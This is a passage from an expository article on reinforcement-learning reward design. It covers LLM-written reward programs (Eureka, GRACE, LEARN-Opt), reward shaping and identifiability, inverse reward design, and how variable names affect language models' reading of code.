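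The missing stage may not fully explain why this program trained better than the expert's. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-4's zero-shot program trained better than this one, and it does give a bonus when the door isn't moving, even when the door is closed. The zero-shot program's comments refer to a drawer, and apart from the import lines it is identical to GPT-4's program for opening a cabinet drawer. So the bonus for stillness probably came from a general idea about cabinets, not a lucky guess about what this expert wanted from this door.

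### When the writer sees only demonstrations

In all of these examples, somebody told GPT-4 the goal. A much more interesting case would be a language model that had to work out the goal from behaviour, and *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. GRACE is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of expert behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. Most recent methods represent that reward as a neural network, but GRACE has a language model write it as a Python program.

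The language model first reads some expert demonstrations and writes an initial set of reward programs. GRACE then scores each program r by how well it separates the states in the demonstrations, S_e, from other states, S_n, which come mostly from a policy that acts at random:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \in S_n}[\log(1 - D_r(s))]$$

$$D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

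D_r(s) is close to 1 when the program gives state s a high reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that state. The score plays the same role as Eureka's fitness function, but it comes from examples and doesn't require anyone to define success.

GRACE selects programs for revision, favouring those with high scores, and shows the language model their code along with states they misclassified. The model writes revised versions, GRACE keeps the best, and the cycle repeats for up to 100 generations. GRACE can also train a policy on the best program and add that policy's behaviour to the negative examples. This helps expose programs that give a policy high reward even when it doesn't act like the expert.

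Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as going to a red ball. With eight expert demonstrations per task, the programs reached an accuracy of 1.0 on demonstrations the language model hadn't seen. With enough expert demonstrations, a single negative example was sufficient to reach 0.95. Policies trained on GRACE's rewards matched or beat policies from GAIL, an older method based on neural networks, even though GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task.

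These results are impressive for so few examples, but an accuracy of 1.0 means only that every expert state received a higher reward than every negative one, not that the program captured the purpose. In BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues also counted only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example. Because an episode ends on success, they had already shown GRACE which state marked success.

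The levels that Sapora and colleagues invented are a harder test, because the language model couldn't have seen them in public code. In one, the agent has to find a key and open the door of the same colour. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded 79% of the time, and policies trained on GRACE's reward only 35%. The other two new levels don't help compare the methods, because even the true reward produced success rates of 9% and 0%. GRACE's reward for the matching door may have had the right goal but guided the policy badly. Even so, perfect accuracy didn't guarantee a reward that worked as well as the true one.

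The claim that GRACE works without a task description needs qualification, because a program that covers several tasks receives the written instruction for each episode. One of the printed programs searches that text for words such as "red" and "ball". The language model therefore had to work out what counts as reaching the ball, but not that the task involved a ball.

### Does GRACE name a purpose or a guess?

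The prompt tells the language model to describe in comments the behaviour it is trying to reproduce, so GRACE's programs contain explicit statements of purpose. These statements change during the search. In one BabyAI example, an early program counts the task as complete when the agent is next to the target, or when the target has disappeared because the agent picked it up. Many generations later, the program requires the target to be directly in front of the agent, and the comment at the top describes this new rule in equally confident wording. Both comments are guesses about the demonstrator's aim, though the later one fits more of the examples.

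The guess is sometimes wrong. On a level where the agent has to open two doors in order, GRACE often ignored the order. On another, where it has to carry two balls to particular rooms, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls without checking where they landed. Sapora and colleagues point out that suitable negative examples would fix these mistakes, but someone has to know the real purpose to recognise which examples are missing.

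GRACE learned a reward program for an Android phone from 12 demonstrations of people setting a timer. The program gives a small reward for opening the timer tab, more for each correct digit and 100 for the full time. A comment in the code reads, "We treat exact digit entry as success (even if not started yet)". The language model had to decide whether the people wanted the timer to run or only wanted the right numbers on the screen. The comment is unusually explicit about that decision, but it doesn't establish which of the two they wanted.

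For the phone tasks, Sapora and colleagues let the language model discard demonstrated screens that it classified as unnecessary for the task. A mistake about the purpose at that stage could affect both the program and the examples used to judge it.

GRACE can also produce a useful reward without naming any purpose. In one MuJoCo task, a one-legged robot called Hopper has to move forward, and the language model sees its state as a list of numbers. The printed program rewards and penalises the values of "feature 0", "feature 5" and so on, with comments about which values are typical of the expert. One term lowers the reward, although its comment describes it as a bonus. The program never refers to hopping, speed or direction. Policies trained on GRACE's rewards for this task still achieved an average return of 2,143, close to the 2,212 from training on the true reward.

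The contrast with BabyAI suggests that meaningful names appear when the language model recognises something in the states or instructions, such as a timer or a red ball, and can supply a purpose for it. GRACE's statistics can show that feature 5 is usually positive when an expert is in control, but not what feature 5 is or why anyone would want it to be positive. The meaningful names record the model's best explanation of what the demonstrator was doing. For most BabyAI levels, that explanation was good enough to train a successful policy, or at least one as successful as the true reward could produce. A name based on the model's explanation is still weaker evidence of the designers' purpose than one that came from their own instruction.

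### When the writer must also define success

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a case between Eureka and GRACE. LEARN-Opt gives the language model a task objective but no fitness function, and replaces the simulator's source code with a plain-language description that the researchers compiled from public documentation and the simulator's code. The five objectives are the same as Eureka's.

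LEARN-Opt has to create its own way of judging the policies. It asks the language model what good behaviour would look like and how to measure it, then has the model turn the answer into code that scores and ranks the policies. It does this three times, and the three resulting scorers vote on the best reward program after each round of training. The language model then revises the winning program.

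The language model's interpretation of the objective now appears in both the reward code and the judges' code. The judges' code should be a clearer statement of what the model thought the goal was, because it doesn't require the intermediate steps that clutter a shaped reward.

But the judges are not an independent check on that interpretation, because LEARN-Opt's reward programs and judges all come from the same language model and the same objective. In Eureka, by contrast, a fitness function written by people can reject a program that follows a faulty task description, as in the door tasks. Using three judges protects against one of them choosing a strange measurement, but much less against a misunderstanding that all three share. If the model takes "run forward as fast as possible" to be about speed alone, its judges will probably accept a squat jump.

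Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each task, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. On average, both systems produced worse policies than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the default on three tasks, which were balancing a pole, making a four-legged robot run and opening a cabinet. Eureka's best reward failed almost completely on the cabinet. It was slightly better than LEARN-Opt's on the quadcopter and the humanoid, but those differences were mostly within the margin of error.

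So a language model can find good rewards without a preset measure of success, at least on tasks as familiar as these. But Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten with their own metrics, such as average forward speed for the humanoid, so the last step still depended on a human definition of success. For the cabinet, their metric counts the steps on which the drawer is open by at least 0.35, although the objective they gave the language model was still "Open the cabinet door".

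## How much of a designer's purpose can be recovered from reward numbers alone?

The words in reward code come from several people and a language model, and some of them are guesses. The reward numbers are also evidence, and researchers were studying what can be inferred from them about a designer years before language models wrote rewards. With enough numbers, an observer can usually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inferring the designer's purpose from that behaviour requires further assumptions, mainly about how the designer chose the numbers.

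### Three kinds of access

A training algorithm has the most limited access, because it gets only the rewards for what the robot actually does. In the drawer task, it receives −0.22, then −0.17 and so on, each paired with what the robot had just done. These rewards show how well that attempt went, and rewards from many attempts show which went best, but they give no information about situations the robot has never reached. If no attempt opens the drawer to 30 centimetres, the bonus of 10 never appears, and the recorded rewards are the same as if the designer had left it out.

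An observer who can query the reward function freely can get the reward for any state, including states that no robot has reached. With the gripper on the handle and the motors idle, the drawer function returns 0.58 at 29 centimetres and 10.60 at 30, so two well-chosen queries are enough to find the bonus. But a robot arm has infinitely many possible states, and thousands of queries could miss a narrow region with an unusual reward.

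Knowing the values everywhere removes that risk. If the observer also knows the discount factor, the termination rule and how the environment responds to actions, they can compute the return of any policy and find the best one. But a complete set of values includes many that the designer never thought about. For example, the drawer function returns 16 for a drawer open by three metres, and probably nobody wanted that.

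In practice, a learner may extract much less information from the rewards it receives than they contain. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on tasks with a hidden rule. The agent sees a sequence of symbols, such as 0s and 1s. It chooses about half of them, and the rest are random. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if the sequence satisfies the rule, for example by containing an even number of 1s. The reward depends only on symbols the agent can see, so enough episodes would provide the information needed to identify the rule.

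Allchin then used a probe, a simple classifier, to test whether the hidden state (here, whether the count so far is even) could be read from the network's internal values. The network could track the state, since it did so perfectly when Allchin trained it on the right answers. With only the reward and a weak training algorithm, it scored 0.66 of the best possible result on the even-number task, about the same as random play (0.67), and the probe did no better than chance. Five times as much training made no difference on this task, although it did allow the network to solve a similar one that involved counting in threes.

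A stronger algorithm, PPO, did better but still often failed. In the hardest rules, no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state, so an agent that loses track of the state cannot recover. The probe failed on 86 of 103 such rules. Most of those agents also earned little reward, and agents rarely earned a high reward without the hidden state.

### A corridor where arriving looks like a punishment

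An observer who knows every value of the reward function still faces the problem that a designer can add a great deal of reward without changing which policy is best. The harmless additions described earlier, which have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), are known as potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that these additions leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, provided that Φ is zero wherever an episode ends. Without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of addition will leave the best policy unchanged.

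A corridor with three positions, s0, s1 and a goal, shows how misleading the new numbers can be. The designer gives a reward of 1 for arriving at the goal and nothing else, and the discount factor is 0.9. Now add shaping with potentials of 0, 5 and 0:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| s1 to goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |

The return from s0 is 0.9 under both the shaped rewards (4.5 + 0.9 × (−4)) and the original reward (0 + 0.9 × 1). But anyone who saw only the shaped rewards would probably conclude that the designer wanted the robot in the middle of the corridor and away from the end.

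After collecting the 4.5, the robot should still go on to the goal rather than stay at s1. Staying now gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 per step, which adds up to −5 after discounting if the robot stays forever. Going to the goal gives −4, so it is better by 1, just as it was before the shaping. Going back to s0 gives −5, so a round trip from s0 gives 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0, and the robot gains nothing by repeating it.

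The general proof uses the same idea. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, contrast this with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A loop of three steps forward and three back then earns 3, so riding in circles forever beats arriving. With a potential, the steps back would lose what the steps forward had gained, and the loop would earn −6, as it did originally. The slides also cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal and not punished for driving away, circled its starting point.

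A potential still records which states the designer considers promising. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates of future reward include the potential. The 5 at s1 therefore works as a hint about where to go, and the designer may not care about s1 at all. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also treats shaping as prior knowledge of how to solve a task, and finds that the usefulness of shaping depends on the learner's initial estimates and the original rewards.

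Hints can greatly affect what a learner picks up. In one of Allchin's experiments, the shaping potential was the exact probability of success, computed from the hidden rule. With this shaping, the probe recovered the hidden state about as well as from networks trained directly to predict it. The shaping did not change the best policy, but it added information about the hidden state to the reward at every step.

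The potential that helps learning most is also one of the least informative to someone watching a successful robot. As Klassen points out, a designer makes learning easy by setting Φ to the best achievable return from each state. In the corridor, Φ is then 0.9 at s0 and 1 at s1, so the shaped rewards for walking straight to the goal are 0 and 0, and only mistakes produce a nonzero reward.

### Removing the shaping again

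An observer who suspects shaping can try to remove it. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search through all the potentials that someone could add to a reward and choose the one that makes the result simplest. In one version, the simplest reward is the one with the smallest average magnitude, which favours functions that are zero nearly everywhere. In another, it is the one that changes least from one step to the next. The method requires only unrestricted queries to the reward function and does not use its code.

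The method was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square. That reward was then obscured with three kinds of shaping, one of them random. In each case the method recovered something close to the original reward, and a person could see at a glance where the goal was. It also worked when the original reward favoured a particular path across the grid.

Similar reasoning works in the corridor if the robot can also stand still or turn back, which gives it five possible moves from s0 and s1. The original function has a non-zero reward for one of them, while every shaped version has at least three, so an observer can find the original by looking for the fewest non-zero rewards. An observer who sees rewards for only the two forward moves can't tell which version is the original. The original rewards for these moves are 0 and 1, but a potential of 1 at s1 changes them to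 0.9 and 0. Both versions have one non-zero reward, and the second looks like the work of a designer who wanted the robot in the middle.

The search assumes that designers have simple goals. That assumption is often reasonable, but the numbers alone don't justify it. The method also helps less when the reward isn't a simple goal plus a potential. When Jenner and Gleave tested it on rewards that neural networks had learned from demonstrations or from comparisons of behaviour, the results were still noisy and hard to read, probably because the networks had learned real errors that no potential could remove. The closeness terms in most of GPT-4's programs would pose a different problem, because no potential cancels them everywhere.

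### What unlimited data would leave open

In many applications nobody has access to the reward function, so researchers have to infer it from other evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what an unlimited amount of each kind of evidence could establish about the reward function. The paper treats each data source as a function f from reward functions to observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂, and the reward is only partially identifiable.

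Their main results include these:

| Source of data | Differences between rewards that remain hidden |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every possible episode | Potential shaping, if the potential is zero at the start; rewards for moves that no episode can reach |
| Comparisons of whole episodes by a judge who errs more often when the returns are close | Potential shaping, if the potential is the same at every starting point; rewards for moves that no episode can reach |
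| The same judge's comparisons of fragments of episodes | Rewards for impossible moves |
| The policy of an expert who usually picks the better action | Any potential shaping; some changes to rewards that depend on chance |
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

The corridor belongs in the first row. Its potential at s0 is zero, so the shaping does not change the return of any episode. Someone who knew all the returns exactly could not tell whether the designer had rewarded the middle or the end.

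A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one, who reveals only which of two episodes is better. If the judge errs more often when the returns are close, an observer can infer how close they are from how often the judge errs. This works only if the observer knows exactly how the error rate depends on the difference in returns, which is hard to know for a real person.

When rewards depend on chance outcomes, two reward functions that lead to the same behavior in one environment can differ in expected reward when the environment changes. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor is equally likely to slide left or right. One designer gives a reward of 1 for either side, and another gives 2 for the left and 0 for the right. The average is 1 in both cases, so an expert would behave the same way under both. If the floor later tilts so that the robot slides right nine times out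 of ten, the averages become 1 and 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the environment's response to an action has changed, the data may place no limit on that action's expected reward. This result requires rewards that vary with where the robot ends up, as they do in the original corridor.

In an unchanged environment, the ambiguity is often harmless. If every reward that fits the data has the same best policy, an engineer who wants only that policy can use any of them. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for most of the sources they consider. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this approach gives only a yes or a no, when the remaining rewards might disagree about something trivial or something disastrous. They measure the disagreement instead. If 𝓡 is the set of rewards that fit the data and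 L(r, x) is the loss from decision x when r is the true reward, they recommend the decision with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x)$$

If that worst case is still unacceptable, the observer needs either more data or a weaker guarantee. Most existing methods, they note, pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one.

Newer work has generalised these limits but not removed them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a potential, unless the observer adds assumptions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general states and actions. The limit also applies to a reward program that a language model infers from demonstrations, as in GRACE.

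An observer who knew the reward function exactly would have more information than any row of the table provides, because all of those observations can be calculated from it, but they could still be wrong about the purpose. The shaped rewards of 4.5 and −4 are exact, but they point to the wrong end of the corridor. The anonymous drawer formula is also exact, but it would fit a drug dose equally well. The reward function may also differ from the purpose because the designer made a mistake.

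### Treating the reward as evidence about its designer

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, allow for mistakes by treating the written reward as a proxy. In their view, an observer should read it as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. They compare this to conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would probably have said so.

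Their running example is a designer called Alice, whose robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Alice prefers dirt paths and writes a reward that favors them. She never thinks about lava, and her test maps contain none, but the robot later encounters it.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Each possible route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The true reward multiplies these features by weights w*, and the proxy multiplies them by weights w̃. The probability that a designer with true weights w* writes the proxy w̃ in training environment M̃ is

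$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\big]\Big)$$

Here π is a model of the routes the robot takes when it follows the proxy. The formula scores those routes with the true weights, so a proxy is likely if it produces behaviour the designer values. The number β represents the designer's skill. Suppose one proxy leads to behaviour worth 3 to Alice and another to behaviour worth 1. With β = 1, she is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write the better one. If β were 0, she would pick at random, and her choice would give no evidence about what she values.

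Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M})\, P(w^*)$$

The last factor, the prior, is what the observer believed about Alice's wishes before seeing the proxy.

The training maps contain no lava, so the proxy's lava weight is multiplied by zero on every route. Alice would be equally likely to write this proxy whether she hates lava, doesn't mind it or loves it. A robot that takes the proxy literally treats the lava weight as Alice's opinion, while a robot using inverse reward design remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

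Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this uncertainty with cautious planning. Their robot sampled many plausible sets of weights, scored each step by the lowest reward any of those sets gave it, and chose the route with the best total. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. The robot mostly avoided the lava, while one that followed the proxy literally crossed it much more often.

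Two variations made the test harder. In the first, the robot had two sensors that gave matching readings of the terrain in training. In the test, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious robot could not tell from the training data which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so it went to the terrain that both sensors classified as the target.

In the second, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The proxy reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the researchers fitted it to samples of those three terrains. Inverse reward design still worked well when the proxy used the raw measurements directly. It did worse when the proxy used a classifier that recognised only the three familiar terrains, so lava had to get one of their labels and was sometimes labelled as the target.

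These results show that a robot can avoid some disasters its designer forgot about, but not that it worked out the designer's dislike of lava. It avoided lava because it was uncertain and cautious, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. Alice was also imaginary, so the researchers generated her proxies themselves, and they left experiments with human designers for later.

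### The assumptions behind the inference

The conclusion about lava depends heavily on what the observer believes about the training environment. Suppose the training maps did contain lava and Alice still gave it a weight of zero. If she thought crossing lava deserved a penalty of 10, then with β = 1 she would have been about 22,000 times as likely to write a proxy that led the robot around it as to write this one. The observer should therefore conclude that she probably doesn't mind lava. But the proxy is the same whether or not the maps contained lava, so the observer can't tell from its numbers which maps she looked at.

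*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer differently, assuming that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. Under that assumption, the absence of lava from Alice's training maps could no longer explain the zero, and an observer would read it as a direct, if imperfect, report of her preferences. Neither model suits every designer. Someone who adjusts a reward until the robot behaves well on a few maps resembles Hadfield-Menell's Alice, while someone who writes down general principles before seeing any maps is closer to the designer in the 2026 paper.

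The observer also needs a set of candidate purposes that includes the real one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of features. They point out that if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those colours would capture what Alice wanted, so the method could not be expected to work. Their simple model of her errors also leaves out systematic biases, such as always forgetting about energy use.

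*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to do well under every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so it needs a less detailed model of the designer. Somebody still has to decide how strong the correlation should be, which amounts to an assumption about how good designers are at writing rewards.

Even if all these assumptions hold, a single proxy contains limited information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of another Alice, who is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 more to avoid a stopover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights on price and stopovers until the assistant picks the right flight in her training example, a $7 nonstop. She never adds a penalty for overnight flights,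 because the assistant hasn't yet picked one by mistake. Her proxy shows that she likes the nonstop flight best, but not how she feels about flying overnight. A person who saw only her choice of flight couldn't work that out either.

Their solution is to repeatedly offer Alice a small set of reward functions and ask which she prefers. Two functions that ignore stops but weight price and overnight flights differently might lead to a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one. Her choice reveals her preference between two suboptimal flights, information that the original proxy didn't contain. In simulations, as few as five questions with small sets of options led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. But the simulated answers came from the same formula that the system used to interpret them, so the simulations don't test whether people choose rewards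 this way.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested their method with people. Participants wrote a separate reward for each of several environments, and the researchers looked for one set of true weights that would explain them all. This took participants 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for every environment at once, and the resulting behaviour lost 69.8% less of the true reward in new environments. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid-world study, participants had to reproduce a route that the researchers had generated from a known reward, so the researchers could check the answer. The study is good evidence that more of a designer's purpose can be recovered from several proxy rewards than from one, at least when that purpose is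 itself a set of weights.

Designers often write a reward, watch what the robot does and then edit out the incentives they didn't intend. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) automates the repair. People compare the trained policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the method lowers the reward only for steps that the original reward had overvalued. The missing information about what the designer wanted comes from these human judgements of behaviour rather than from closer study of the original reward numbers.

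Eureka satisfies the main assumption of inverse reward design unusually well, because it chooses reward programs by the behaviour they produce in a known simulator. But the "true reward" here is the fitness function. An observer who applied inverse reward design to the program that led a humanoid to throw its package could at best infer that the package had to arrive. The observer could not recover the instruction to push the package, because that instruction played no part in the score.

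## What do names, comments and separate components add to the numbers?

Anyone who has a reward program can run it on any situation to get its numbers. They can also see the formula, how the author divided it into components, the names and the comments. The program GPT-4 wrote for Eureka's cabinet task is short enough to show what each of these contributes.

### A drawer reward without its names

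Anonymised code has meaningless placeholders for names but behaves exactly as before. Ma and colleagues print the original program. With placeholders, with the constants written into the formulas, and without the comments and the dictionary of components, it looks like this:

```python
def f0(a0, a1, a2, a3, a4):
    v0 = torch.norm(a0 - a1, dim=-1)
    v1 = torch.norm(a3 - a1, dim=-1)
    v2 = torch.norm(a4 - a1, dim=-1)
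    v3 = a2[:, 3]
    v4 = 1.0 / (1.0 + 20.0 * v0)
    v5 = torch.exp(-20.0 * (v1 + v2))
    v6 = torch.exp(20.0 * v3)
    return v4 + v5 + v6
```

The names `torch.norm` and `torch.exp` have to stay because they belong to a software library. Here, `torch.norm` computes the distance between two points, and `torch.exp` is the exponential function.

A careful reader can work out a lot from this. Four of the inputs seem to be positions. The term `v4` is largest when `a0` reaches `a1`, and `v5` is largest when `a3` and `a4` both reach `a1`. Someone who knows robotics might guess that `a3` and `a4` are two fingers, since the formula treats them alike. The last term, `v6`, grows with a single number taken from `a2`. That number must matter most, because `v6` has no upper limit in the code, while `v4` and `v5` cannot exceed 1.

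But the reader can't tell what the number measures, just as with the anonymous formula for the invented drawer. In the original program, the line `drawer_opening = cabinet_dof_pos[:, 3]` takes one column from a table of joint positions, and only the name `drawer_opening` connects that column to a drawer. Cardenoso and Caarls's system deals with the same problem by having one language model list which quantity each position in the robot's measurements holds. Another model then uses the list to write the reward.

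The names have the opposite weakness, since they identify the task but make the grasping terms and the opening term look about equally important. The constants show how fast the opening term really grows:

| Drawer opening | Value of the opening term |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 403 |
| 0.39 (counts as success) | 2,440 |

Once the drawer is open by about 0.055, the opening term has risen by 2, the maximum combined value of the two grasping terms. Opening the drawer from 0.38 to 0.39 adds about 440 more. After the first small pull, grasping the handle adds almost nothing to the reward except by making it possible to pull further.

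The success threshold of 0.39 is in the fitness function, not in the program, and the program's opening term keeps growing past it. So a reader with the full program, names included, would conclude that the designers wanted the drawer open as far as it would go, though the task sentence specifies only that the robot should open the cabinet door.

Some names are much less helpful than `drawer_opening`. In another Eureka task, two robot hands pass an object from one palm to the other. The human-written reward takes four inputs, `object_pos`, `object_rot`, `goal_pos` and `goal_rot`, and compares the object's position and orientation with the goal's. A specialist would probably recognise the formula for the angle between two orientations without any names. From the names, the reader also learns that one thing is an object and the other is a goal. None of the names refers to hands or passing,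 so the same program could be used for almost any task that involves moving an object to a target.

### What happens to ordinary programs

Researchers have measured the effect of removing names from ordinary software. *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) describes code as having an algorithmic channel, which determines what the computer does, and a natural language channel, which explains the program's purpose to people.

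Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested how much language models rely on the second channel. They replaced the names in Python programs with placeholders, without changing what the programs did, and asked four models to summarise both versions. GPT-4o scored each summary from 1 to 5 against a reference summary, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

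The programs came from two benchmarks. ClassEval contains classes (bundles of related functions) of the kind that application programmers write, such as a Minesweeper game. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to competition problems. The scores for summaries of whole classes and of competition solutions were:

| Model | ClassEval, with names | ClassEval, without | LiveCodeBench, with names | LiveCodeBench, without |
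|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Removing the names lowered the models' scores by an average of 18.6 points on ClassEval and only 3.4 on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o identified the Minesweeper game and described how a player wins when the code had its original names, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

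Le and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how the programs are written. Competition programmers use very short names, with a median length of about two characters compared with eight in ClassEval, so removing them loses less information. The purpose of a competition program is also usually just to carry out its algorithm. One of their examples turns a string into a palindrome by comparing each letter with its mirror image and keeping the smaller one, and a reader who follows those steps knows what the program is for. The structure of the Minesweeper code also contains the game's rules, but the reader has to recognise them as the rules of a game.

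GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models under test, so it might have favoured summaries that resemble its own. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because GPT-4o's scores fell the most on ClassEval. The marking also penalises a summary that describes every step correctly but misses the code's purpose. The scores are therefore a good measure of whether a model identified the purpose, but a low score doesn't show that it misunderstood the steps.

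Le and colleagues tested the steps separately by asking models to predict a program's output. Renaming variables can't change the output, yet GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.2% on complex ClassEval programs and from 82.9% to 75.5% on complex competition programs. Memorization seems to explain part of the drop. When Le and colleagues changed the inputs in ways that changed the correct output, GPT-4o still gave the old answer 13 times on competition programs with their original names, compared with five times when the names were replaced with placeholders that are hard to tell apart.

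Memorization could also make a model seem better at reading reward code than it is. The name `franka_grasp_pos` refers to a make of robot arm, and a model whose training data included the public benchmark could use the name to recall the official task description. It would then report the right purpose without having inferred it from the code.

### Recognising a purpose is easier than stating one

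How much the names matter also depends on the reader's task. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this with Face/Off, a method that renames whatever it can without changing a program's behaviour. Its anonymous version replaces names with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`.

In one task, a model sees a program and a description and decides whether they match. In another, it chooses between the right description and an unrelated one. In a third, it sees the beginning of a program and writes the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the original names and with placeholders.

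| Model | Does this description match? | Which of two descriptions matches? | Complete the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 → 67.6 | 92.8 → 81.4 | 66.9 → 65.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 → 87.6 | 98.6 → 98.6 | 62.2 → 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 → 85.3 | 99.0 → 98.6 | 86.2 → 89.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 → 79.7 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 88.2 → 83.9 |

In the first task, the models almost never accepted a wrong description. Their accuracy fell without the original names because they rejected more of the right ones. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the right descriptions when the program had its original names and 59% when it had placeholders. But when the models could compare two descriptions, three of the four did about as well without names as with them. The anonymous programs evidently contained enough information to rule out an unrelated description, even when a model might reject the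 right one on its own.

Names mattered more in a search task, where a system had to rank many programs by how well they fit a description, than in the easier task of choosing between two unrelated descriptions. On a scale where 100 means the right program always came first, OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 scored 91.5 with the original names and 72.2 with placeholders. Models also wrote worse summaries when the names were replaced. Word overlap with the reference summary, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 17.8 to 14.4 for GPT-4o-mini and from 19.9 to 15.9 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a summary can't reuse words that are no longer in the program.

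Shen and colleagues also tested whether names matter when the surrounding code is enough to answer the question. They chose 317 variables whose type (a number, a list and so on) could be inferred from how the program used them, and replaced only those variables' names with placeholders. This lowered three models' accuracy in identifying the types by at most 3.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

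A reader can work out the relative size of the terms in a reward program from the arithmetic, but working out what the terms refer to depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who knew that the anonymous drawer program belonged to one of Eureka's 29 tasks could probably pick the right task, because few of them involve one arm, two fingers and a single moving joint. Someone without a list of candidate tasks would have to guess.

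Shen and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier for these tasks, and *When Names Disappear* used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models would surely recognise more programs from their structure, and Minesweeper is probably easy for them. But names still influence newer models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled code. A better model would also gain little on the anonymous drawer program, because nothing in the code distinguishes a drawer from any other joint that should move a long way.

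### Which kind of code is a reward function?

The drawer program's naming is much closer to ClassEval's than to that of competition code. It has 17 variable names, including its inputs, with a median length of 17 characters.

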